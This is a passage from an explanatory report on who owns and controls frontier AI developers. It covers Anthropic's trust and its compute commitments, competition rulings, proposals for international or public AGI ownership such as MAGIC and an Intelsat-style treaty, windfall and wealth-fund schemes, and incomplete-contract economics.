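Others question the choice of trustees. Anthropic's executives picked the first five, and trustees have since elected their successors for one-year terms. In October 2026 one of the five seats was empty, and the others were held by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields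 of expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees don't need to evaluate models themselves if they can choose directors who understand the evaluations, but in October the board's safety and risk committee was made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

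The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may have one. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, held 9,410 shares before the sale, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Hastings could not personally profit from the fund's shares, and the sums are small for a billionaire.

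Some legal scholars fear instead that bodies like the trust are too strong. Fortune (2026) describes their "Ben & Jerry's risk", that guardians of a mission will harm investors and defeat the mission too. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social purpose. The directors and Unilever eventually fought in court. Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors. They could delay a useful medical model out of excessive caution, or pick poor directors with nobody outside the company able to object. Founders and employees can overrule the trustees, which gives some protection.

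Anthropic's broader reply is that it will accept commercial losses. It warns investors in the prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Amodei holds much of the power to break this promise, and the company's structure makes it easier for him to keep it when outside shareholders object than when the company needs money to pay its bills.

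### What the partners may do with Claude

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms, so no partner has the exclusive position that Microsoft once had with OpenAI. No company is publicly known to hold a licence to Anthropic's future models or a right to study its training methods. Microsoft obtained both kinds of rights from OpenAI. Such a licence could exist without outsiders knowing, because the contracts are mostly unpublished and coverage of the prospectus has concentrated on votes and spending. But it would be hard to leave out of a prospectus, because investors would want to know that a competitor could use the company's main asset.

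Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, has described copying a provider's software into accounts that Amazon operates and the provider cannot access. Amazon may therefore host Claude and hold a copy of its weights without the right to modify the model, train another on its outputs or keep it after the agreement ends. To withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic would need a contract that obliges Amazon to stop serving it to customers.

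Anthropic could more easily hold back a model it had never released. If no partner has a right to unreleased models, four directors can shelve one and their decision is final. OpenAI's directors may not have had the final say over GPT-6.1 Astra, which Microsoft's licence possibly covered.

According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust cannot veto a transfer, but it could ask its directors to vote against one. A partner that wanted to license Claude's weights on the terms Microsoft got from OpenAI would therefore have to persuade a board that the trust had been able to warn. How much this power matters depends on how capable a model has to be and whether placing it on a partner's cloud counts as a transfer.

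### The bills for computing power

Mint, republishing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay more than $475 billion for computing capacity over seven to ten years. Google and Amazon will each receive around $110 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of these deals even if it uses less capacity than it has bought. By 10 November its total commitments, including leases, had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

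Those payments come to nearly $6 billion a month. If the board held back a major model for three months, Anthropic would owe about $18 billion over that time, even if the delay reduced its sales. In September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic has since told investors about bills that it can pay comfortably only if its revenue keeps growing. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, and four such quarters would not quite cover the coming year's commitments, let alone salaries.

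The pressure isn't immediate, however. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale and a parallel sale to business partners brought in roughly another $105 billion. It could pay at the coming year's rate for about three years with no revenue. With that much cash, it can afford to delay a model or turn down a partner that offers easier terms in exchange for a licence. OpenAI was in a much weaker position when it negotiated with Microsoft in 2019.

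Buying from several suppliers also helps. Amazon and Google together account for only about a quarter of the $900.9 billion. If one raised its prices or asked for rights over Claude, Anthropic could move some work to the other, though adapting its software to different chips would take time.

An article in The Register, quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), points out that many of these suppliers are also rivals. Google, for example, makes Gemini. The largest contract Mint lists is with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models. Anthropic would pay it $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk could therefore remove a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity in three months without having any votes in the company. Both sides have the same right to cancel, but SpaceXAI would lose a customer, while Anthropic might be unable to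 train its next model on time.

Partners are also supplying more of Anthropic's capital. Alongside the public sale, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock. Anthropic will spend some of this money on their chips and cloud services, much as OpenAI did with part of Microsoft's 2019 investment.

### What the competition authorities found

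Before the share sale, FTC staff in the US examined the terms of these partnerships and the harm they might do. Britain's CMA had to decide whether each partnership counted as a merger that it could review.

The FTC's staff report of January 2025 found that OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend a large portion of their partners' investment on those partners' cloud services. The staff were concerned that the deals could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other companies to get, make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lack. The last concern applies most clearly to Google, which could learn how Anthropic trains and runs models that compete directly with Gemini. The report did not find that any of the companies had broken the law.

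The CMA can review a deal only if one company gains at least material influence over another and the deal is large enough. To assess influence, the CMA looks first at votes. A holding above 25 percent usually confers material influence, and the CMA may examine one of 15 percent or more. It also considers board seats and commercial ties, such as dependence on a supplier.

| Partnership | Decision | Reason the CMA could not review it |
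|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too small: Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the companies did not reach a 25 percent share of supply |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft already had material influence from 2019 and had not moved up to control |

The CMA therefore never ruled on whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Its finding about Google suggests that a large investment, non-voting shares and a cloud contract are not enough by themselves to give an investor material influence. Microsoft, which the CMA found did have material influence over OpenAI, also had an exclusive licence and a much more dominant role in supplying computing power.

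Anthropic was far smaller when both decisions were made. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its worldwide revenue as $41 million in 2023, so it could not have had £70 million of sales in Britain that year. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would probably now meet the size test that ended the Amazon case, even though Parliament has since raised the turnover threshold to £100 million.

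The CMA could not reopen the old cases, because it generally has four months to act after a deal is completed and made public. A new transaction, such as Google and Microsoft's purchase of more stock in November 2026, can start a new four-month period. The shares carry no votes, so the CMA would have to base any finding of influence on the cloud contracts. Anthropic could answer that it now buys from more suppliers than it did in 2024, and that its founders can outvote every other shareholder.

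## Proposals for public ownership

Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, but no public body chooses who runs either company. People who think AGI is too important for this arrangement have proposed two alternatives. In the first, a government or group of states would build and own AGI. In the second, private companies would still build and own it, but the public would hold shares in them or receive part of their profits.

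State ownership is mainly a way for the government to control what a dangerous system may do, while a public stake mostly gives the public a share of the profits.

### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a form of state ownership in which a treaty would create a single organisation, MAGIC, and make it illegal for anyone else to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block any training run that used more than a suggested limit of 10^24 calculations. MAGIC would lower the limit as programmers learned to do more with less computing.

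MAGIC would work in one of the most heavily guarded facilities on Earth, with no connection to the internet. Its researchers would face prison for leaking secrets and could not do similar work elsewhere after leaving. They would begin with narrow systems for problems such as curing cancer and move on to general systems only if their methods proved safe.

Hausenloy and colleagues are much less specific about ownership. They do not say who would own MAGIC's models or IP, or specify a voting rule. Members would share the benefits equitably. That is easy with a medical discovery, because every country can use the same formula, but harder with a model that does people's jobs, because members would have to divide the income. They might not get the model itself, since MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it even with member states.

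*Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risks, includes the same plan and promises that it would bring "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. An organisation with one vote per state and one that weighted votes by population could both fit that description, but they would make very different decisions.

The proposal also includes no compensation for companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to stop training their largest models, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 would cover models that OpenAI could no longer legally build. US companies would probably sue. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, so a government that takes one may owe compensation. But a ban on future training takes nothing that a company already has, and a court might well treat it as ordinary regulation.

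The main objection to MAGIC is that whoever controlled it would control the only AGI in the world, with no rival laboratory to expose or counter an abuse. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that one secretive centre would probably make slower progress than many independent groups, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They argue that competition is the greater danger, because companies in a race favour systems that are commercially attractive but unsafe. This supports stopping the race, but it leaves open who could restrain MAGIC. They also set aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

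### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes a successful international project, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Other writers had compared an AGI project to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think satellites are a closer match in one respect, because people would use AGI, like satellites, mostly for commercial purposes.

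In 1962 the US Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up the satellite network with other countries. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. The US, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries signed an interim agreement creating Intelsat in 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

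Members put in capital and paid for the service. In exchange, they earned a return on their investment and had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the network, which Intelsat first estimated from telephone traffic. The US started with 60.1 percent, and a limit on the votes of new members kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. For 14 kinds of important decision, however, the US needed allies with another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the US also needed the support of at least some of the Europeans. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the US needed only another 8.5 percent for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, so those three allies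 were enough. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

The US got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), came into force in 1973. Intelsat itself owned the satellites and all its other property. Each member's investment share matched its share of the network's use, so a country that accounted for 5 percent of the traffic supplied 5 percent of the capital and held a 5 percent financial interest.

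Board votes came from the same shares, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If one governor's share was 46 percent and the board had 20 others, each of the 20 gained 0.3 points. The board could settle a question of substance in two ways:

- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes approved it; or
- all but three of the governors approved it, however few votes they had.

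With 40 percent, the US could block the first route on its own, but it could still lose by the second if fewer than three other governors sided with it. A separate assembly, with one vote per country, decided on amendments to the treaty but otherwise mostly gave opinions.

### Why the members privatised it

Intelsat's treaty discouraged competition without banning it. A member that wanted its own international satellites had to consult the assembly, which could only make a recommendation.

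As satellites became cheaper, President Reagan determined in 1984 that competing systems were in the US national interest, and the company PanAmSat began launching them in 1988. Fibre-optic cables also took more of the traffic (Hecker 2005, *Telecommunications*, testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit office).

The new companies complained that Intelsat was hard to sue and often paid no tax. They also complained that many of its members were state telephone companies that regulated their own markets, so the body deciding whether to admit a competitor was often a part-owner of Intelsat. Some members had also concluded that an organisation of governments was too slow to compete. The members decided in 1999 to privatise Intelsat, and in July 2001 they transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda. Each member received shares in proportion to its investment. Four private investors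 bought the company in January 2005. A small intergovernmental body remained to monitor the company's public service obligations.

Forethought adds that Intelsat had to charge every country the same price. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too, and the rich members lost interest in supporting them. After the Cold War, the US also had less reason to win over developing countries with satellites.

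Intelsat kept its position only while private companies could not match it and its largest member wanted it to continue. An AGI project would face the same pressure much sooner if companies outside it could build comparable systems, because AI models go out of date faster than satellites. If the project followed Intelsat's example, its member states would convert their interests into shares and sell them, leaving AGI privately owned.

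### A draft treaty for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". MacAskill calls the draft a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but it answers the questions that the MAGIC proposal leaves open.

The founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. The organisation would own the IP in its work, including the models. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its approval to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations, a thousand times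 the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested just over two years earlier.

The US would receive 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that had not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote, so a company that bought equity would just receive profits.

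Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the US would have by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or handing its IP to a company, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders together would have 67 percent, just enough. But if companies and individuals bought the entire 23 percent, and the organisation counted only shares that carry votes, the US would have 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary includes a further requirement that would prevent this: two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must also agree. The draft treaty omits that requirement, and a final version would have to include it to give the other founders a real check on the US.

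The proposal also has physical safeguards. The founders would hold separate pieces of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. These measures probably matter more than the voting rules, because a country with a complete copy of the weights and enough computers could ignore a vote.

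If a public organisation hired an existing developer to build its model, the developer's commercial partners could claim rights to it. If OpenAI built the model, for example, Microsoft might argue that its licence through 2032 covers every model OpenAI develops. The public organisation could reply that OpenAI was only a contractor and never owned the model. Before choosing a company, the organisation would need to see that company's agreements with its commercial partners.

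The most obvious objection is that the proposal leaves out most of the world. MacAskill acknowledges that the list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but doubts that the US would accept a broader one. In the 1960s the US likewise kept the Intelsat negotiations out of the United Nations because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation. The founding group also excludes Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, to make it easier for China to join later.

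The reserved 10 percent is meant to give excluded countries a reason to cooperate. Half would be divided equally among them and half by population. If the organisation made a profit of $1 trillion and about 190 countries qualified, a country of 20 million people would receive roughly $385 million, or $19 a person. The US share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 for each American, although the US would have paid for its equity. The payments to excluded countries would not come close to replacing wages if AGI took over much of their people's work.

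Another objection, from a reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on an online forum, is that a project with many members could hardly stop the technology from spreading. Forethought's answer is to give full technical access to a few countries that trust each other and restricted access to the rest, which would make leaks less likely but also make the project less international.

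Cost may be the hardest obstacle. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A run ten times larger would cost more than the US federal government spends in a year, and the other eight founders would owe $1.5 trillion of that cost. MacAskill admits that governments might find such sums politically difficult.

### A US government project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The commission did not specify who would own the resulting AGI. Power over this national project would rest with the president, who directs the agencies, and Congress, which provides the money.

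A government that pays for AGI does not automatically own it. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, the federal law at issue in *Stanford v. Roche*, and under later presidential orders, a contractor can usually keep its inventions, while the government gets a free licence to use them. When a defence contractor writes software entirely at public expense, the government normally gets unlimited rights to use and share it, but the contractor can still hold the copyright. It is uncertain how these rules would apply to model weights, which may not be covered by patent or copyright. Without special contract terms, a contractor could keep selling AGI that taxpayers had financed.

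The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium works on special terms, taking only its costs plus a fee of one dollar and giving up any patents. An AI company would want far more, because it would be handing over the main thing it sells, while DuPont had a large business elsewhere.

| Proposal | Who owns the IP | Who votes | How firms are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Not specified | Not specified | No payment |
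| Intelsat under its permanent treaty | Intelsat owned the satellites, and its board set policy on inventions | Members, by use, up to 40 percent each | Contracts after open bidding |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | The organisation | Countries, by equity; 52 percent for the US | Development contracts, and non-voting equity if they buy it |
| US project (2024) | Not specified; contractors keep much by default | No voting shares | Multi-year contracts |

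Critics of a US project fear abuse of power more than waste. A president who controlled the only AGI might use it to watch opponents, or to replace officials and soldiers who would refuse an illegal order. Forethought lists the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship as a reason to prefer an international project. It answers the same objection to an international project by arguing that each country would fear the others and insist on checks. The US would have a majority of the votes, which weakens this argument.

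Supporters of a national project can answer that Congress, the courts and elections restrain a president, while only shareholders elect Alphabet's directors. But Congress and the courts can restrain a secret project only if they know what is happening inside it. Companies can also check a government by refusing its requests, and nationalisation would remove that check.

State projects may also be slow. Forethought fears that bureaucracy could cause an international project to fall behind competitors or make mistakes that let AI escape human control. It notes that Intelsat took only two years to go from an act of Congress to an international agreement. But the US already led in satellites, and Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the agreement existed. Private companies now own most of the relevant chips and employ the leading AI researchers. A government that contracted with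 these companies would lose less time than one that built its own laboratory, but it would also depend more on them.

### Why the public might need a share

Other proposals leave AGI with private companies but change who receives the returns. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains why such a change might become urgent. In an industrial economy, output is Y = A F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital such as factories, and L is labour. Capital can grow quickly but the number of workers cannot, so labour is scarce and wages rise. In rich countries, output has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, and the value of labour has risen with it.

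With AGI and capable robots, the formula becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that can do any human job. Because M is added to L, an employer can replace a worker with a machine without losing output. If a company can rent an artificial accountant for $3 an hour, it has no reason to pay a human accountant more than that for the same work. The income would go to the owners of the machines and the models.

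Korinek assumes for the sake of argument that AGI arrives and robots soon follow. If people keep an advantage in some jobs, wages might hold up much better. But public shares are easier to arrange before anyone knows how much they will be worth.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The share owed would depend on the size of those profits relative to world output, so payments would become large only if AI had transformed the world economy. In their illustrative scale, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

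Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, close to its present level, and an AI company makes a profit of $3 trillion.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0 percent | Nothing |
| From $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1 percent | $10.8 billion |
| From $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion | 20 percent | $360 billion |
| Total | About 12 percent of the profit | $370.8 billion |

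A company with a profit of $150 billion, which would make it one of the most profitable in the world, would owe only $300 million. Shareholders might therefore accept the clause while such profits seem remote. OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns had a similar purpose.

The clause gives recipients no votes, so they could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A company could also avoid payments. If the company in the example spent another $1.8 trillion on research, its profit would fall to $1.2 trillion and its payment to $10.8 billion. It might instead book its profits in a sister company that never signed. A careful contract could cover affiliates and limit deductions, but someone with the money and the legal right to sue would have to enforce it.

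Governments can already tax profits, but a tax on a US company mostly benefits Americans, while a company could promise to make windfall payments to people anywhere. Someone in Malawi may therefore gain more from such a promise than from a US tax law. But the promise is less reliable than a tax, because a company rich enough to owe the money would be powerful enough to press for new terms.

### Altman's equity fund and later proposals

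A claim on shares is harder to avoid than a claim on profits, because a company that makes no profit today can still be very valuable. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment in money and shares, which Altman estimated could reach about $13,500 within a decade.

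An AI company worth $1 trillion would hand over $25 billion of shares in the first year. Over ten years of annual transfers, the public would receive about 22 percent of the company. Ordinary shares would presumably carry votes, but a company could offer non-voting shares instead, as Anthropic does for its business partners. If citizens each received a few shares, they would have no more control over the company than other small shareholders. If they could sell those shares, poorer citizens might sell early and miss most of the gains.

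In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of possible responses to AI's effects on the economy, which included national wealth funds with stakes in AI as an option for a rapid upheaval. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. Such a fund would hold the investments collectively, so citizens could not sell their claims, but it could pay out the returns.

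The companies have a financial interest in these ideas. A fund that bought new shares would give them capital, and voters who received an annual cheque from AI companies might oppose rules that would reduce it. The proposals could still be good ones, but this interest is a good reason to look closely at how a fund would get its shares. Existing owners would bear a cost if the shares came from a tax, but not if the fund bought them at market price.

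### What Norway and Intel show about votes

Norway has run a public wealth fund since the 1990s. It invests the state's oil income in foreign companies, is worth about $2 trillion, and owns on average about 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies. The government normally spends about 3 percent of the fund's value a year.

Norway's central bank manages the country's sovereign wealth fund and votes its shares at thousands of company meetings. The fund may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any company, so it usually has to persuade other shareholders to win a vote. In November 2025 it voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, but the package passed with about 75 percent of the vote.

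The US government took a different kind of stake in August 2025, when it converted $8.9 billion of promised grants into just under 10 percent of the chip maker Intel. This made it one of Intel's largest shareholders, but its shares give it little say in the company because it has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything.

| Public holding | Size | Votes |
|---|---|---|
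| Norway's fund | About 1.5 percent of listed companies on average | Votes its own shares, up to 10 percent of any company |
| US stake in Intel | Just under 10 percent | Votes with Intel's board, with limited exceptions |
| Windfall Clause | A claim on very large profits, but no shares | None |
| Altman's equity fund | Grows by 2.5 percent of market value a year | Not settled; depends on the class of shares |

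### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owned part of an AI company would lose money whenever its regulators delayed the company's work. If a safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, a fund with 20 percent of the shares would lose $20 billion. Intelsat's competitors complained about the same conflict of interest, because the state telephone companies that owned part of Intelsat also decided who could enter their markets.

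Norway reduces this conflict by investing only abroad, in companies that it mostly does not regulate. An American fund could not do the same without excluding the US companies most likely to build AGI. Even so, in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions during a review, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

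But governments already profit from the companies they regulate. The US takes 21 percent of corporate profits in federal tax, which gives it a larger interest in a company's earnings than a 5 percent stake would. A stake does worsen the conflict in one way, because its value changes every day and a minister can see within minutes how much a decision has lowered it. A fund whose independent managers had no power over safety rules would answer much of the objection.

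Some critics object that these funds give the public returns but no control. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which is charitable rather than public, holds about 5 percent of the company and has no vote. Supporters can reply that a public fund doesn't need votes, because a government can restrict dangerous models by law whether or not it owns shares.

A government can also hold a "golden share", which lets it veto certain company decisions but carries no claim on profits. The US government received one when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, and the president can use it to block decisions such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI company could give the public a veto over transferring model weights to a commercial partner. The share would also have to cover the company's licences, because a veto over new transfers would not recover a copy that a partner already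 held.

Most public funds would also exclude foreigners. Altman's fund would pay only US citizens, although AGI could reduce wages everywhere. Other countries can buy shares in listed AI companies, but the poorest have little money to invest. Of the proposals for private AGI, only the Windfall Clause was meant from the start to benefit people in every country.

### What anyone has adopted

As of November 2026, no group of states appears to have set up MAGIC or an Intelsat for AGI, and Congress does not appear to have funded the project its commission recommended. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. President Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a US sovereign wealth fund, but no law seems to have created one on the scale Altman or OpenAI described.

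A more modest measure became law in July 2025. The US government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track the US stock market. The children will therefore own a small part of every large listed AI company, but the fund managers will cast the shareholder votes.

Some wealthy states have bought shares. Singapore's state investor GIC put money into Anthropic, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, put money into OpenAI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns a little over 1 percent of Microsoft, which owns about 24 percent of OpenAI. Norwegians indirectly own roughly 0.3 percent of OpenAI, worth between $2 billion and $3 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation.

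## Arguments for and against a partner's rights to AGI

No government has taken over the development of AGI, so private investors still pay for it, and the largest of them are companies that could use the technology themselves. The usual argument for giving such a partner rights to AGI has three steps:

1. Building AGI takes more money than a developer has, so someone else must supply it.
2. Nobody will supply it without rights to the result.
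3. Partners should therefore have rights to AGI.

### Whether developers need a partner's money

Spending trends support the first step. According to Korinek, the leading AI companies have roughly tripled their investment in computing power every year. In 2024 he thought a single training run might cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if the trend continued.

His other figures weaken the point. Algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and chips double in efficiency every two years. Together these gains cut the cost of training a model to a given standard by more than 70 percent a year, so one that costs $10 billion today would cost about $800 million in two years. A developer therefore needs enormous sums to build AGI first, but far less to build it a few years later. It may still have good reason to want to be first, for example if it thinks its competitors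 are careless.

A developer may also be able to raise the money without a partner. The public buyers in Anthropic's record share sale got no licence to Claude. OpenAI could not have raised money this way in 2019, when it had almost no revenue. A developer depends most on a partner when it is young, and the rights it grants then can last after it stops needing the partner. OpenAI can now raise money from many investors, but Microsoft's licence through 2032 grew out of terms OpenAI accepted when it had few alternatives.

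### The problem of hold-up

The second step relies on the hold-up problem. Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier sections, asks the cloud company Cirrus to build data centres around its next model. Once Cirrus has spent the money, Halden could demand a higher price for access to the model. Cirrus can foresee this, so it may refuse to build anything.

The companies can't avoid the problem by contract, because no contract can settle every detail in advance. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a power station next to a coal mine. The station's boiler works badly with impure coal, and there are too many possible impurities to list. The companies learn only later that the problem is, say, ash. If the station's owner also owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig somewhere else.

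Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves out. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. A licence to one named model is a specific right, whereas a licence to everything a developer builds over the next ten years comes much closer to ownership.

In the model, the two companies can always make a new deal once they know what has happened. Each gets what it would have had without the new deal, plus half of the extra value the deal creates.

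Suppose Cirrus has to spend $100 billion, and the finished system is worth $180 billion if Cirrus and Halden cooperate and nothing if they don't. Cirrus will get half, or $90 billion, and lose $10 billion, so it does not invest, although the system would have been worth far more than it cost. If Halden first grants Cirrus a licence certain to be worth $108 billion, Cirrus makes an $8 billion profit and goes ahead. Halden keeps $72 billion instead of getting nothing.

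But Cirrus might not need a licence. Suppose it could rent the data centres to other customers for $50 billion. A deal with Halden would then add $130 billion of value, and Cirrus would get its $50 billion plus half of that, or $115 billion, so it would invest even without rights to the model. But if Halden could also earn $40 billion by taking the model to another cloud company, Cirrus would get only $95 billion and would again refuse to invest.

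| Situation (billions of dollars) | Cirrus without a deal | Value added by a deal | Cirrus receives | Does it invest 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence, no other use for the data centres | 0 | 180 | 90 | No |
| Licence agreed in advance | Not needed | Not needed | 108 | Yes |
| No licence, data centres could earn 50 elsewhere | 50 | 130 | 115 | Yes |
| The same, but Halden could earn 40 elsewhere | 50 | 90 | 95 | No |

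With these numbers, Cirrus invests without a licence whenever its alternative is worth at least $20 billion more than Halden's. So hold-up is a serious problem only for spending that has little value outside the partnership. Most data centres can run any company's models, and cloud companies have recently had more demand than they could meet. Microsoft was more exposed through the research its own AI teams gave up, which it could not have replaced quickly.

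### Who else can say no

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht could learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100, and the only customer, a tycoon, would value the meals at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon, and the three split the 240 equally. The chef would get 80, less than the cost of learning, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him and gets 120, which is enough to make learning worthwhile.

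Each extra party that can block a project and charge for its consent makes investment less attractive. If a third company held a patent that Halden's system needed, Cirrus's share of the $180 billion would fall from $90 billion to $60 billion. A safety committee can also block a project, but it doesn't reduce Cirrus's share in this way if it cannot sell its approval. Cirrus would still face the risk that the committee stops the model, and might want a higher return to compensate.

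Generous rights for the partner can also discourage the developer. Suppose Halden has to spend $75 billion on research. The project still costs less in total than the $180 billion it produces, but a licence worth $108 billion to the partner would leave Halden with only $72 billion, so Halden won't start. Both companies would profit if the licence were worth $102 billion. Grossman and Hart conclude that giving one side control strengthens its incentive to invest and weakens the other's, so control should go to the side whose investment matters more.

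They also show that when a decision matters a great deal to one company and very little to the other, the first company should control it. Cirrus should therefore decide how Halden's model fits into its office software, while Halden should decide how to train the next model. The decision to withdraw a dangerous model matters a great deal to both, so the theory does not settle who should make it.

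These models leave out a lot. Grossman and Hart assume that a single manager runs each firm and receives all its returns. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) criticises Hart and Moore's version because, taken literally, it explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Neither model helps much in analysing a nonprofit that controls a company, or 700 employees who threaten to leave together.

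More importantly, the models count only the gains to the parties to the deal. A licence can be efficient for Halden and Cirrus but harm everyone else, and most objections to a partner's rights are about that harm.

### Microsoft invested without rights to AGI

Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI under terms that excluded AGI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic without any publicly known licence to its future models. So it is not literally true that nobody will invest without rights to AGI.

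Defenders of excluding AGI from Microsoft's rights can point out that Microsoft still got rights to nearly everything else, and that it did not value the AGI rights highly in 2019 because AGI seemed remote.

An early version of a well-known economic model fits this explanation. In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) recalls that he and Philippe Aghion first assumed that entrepreneurs are more optimistic than their investors. Under that assumption, an entrepreneur wants to keep control of the outcomes they disagree about most and will give up control of the others. Similarly, OpenAI kept the rights to AGI and licensed nearly everything else.

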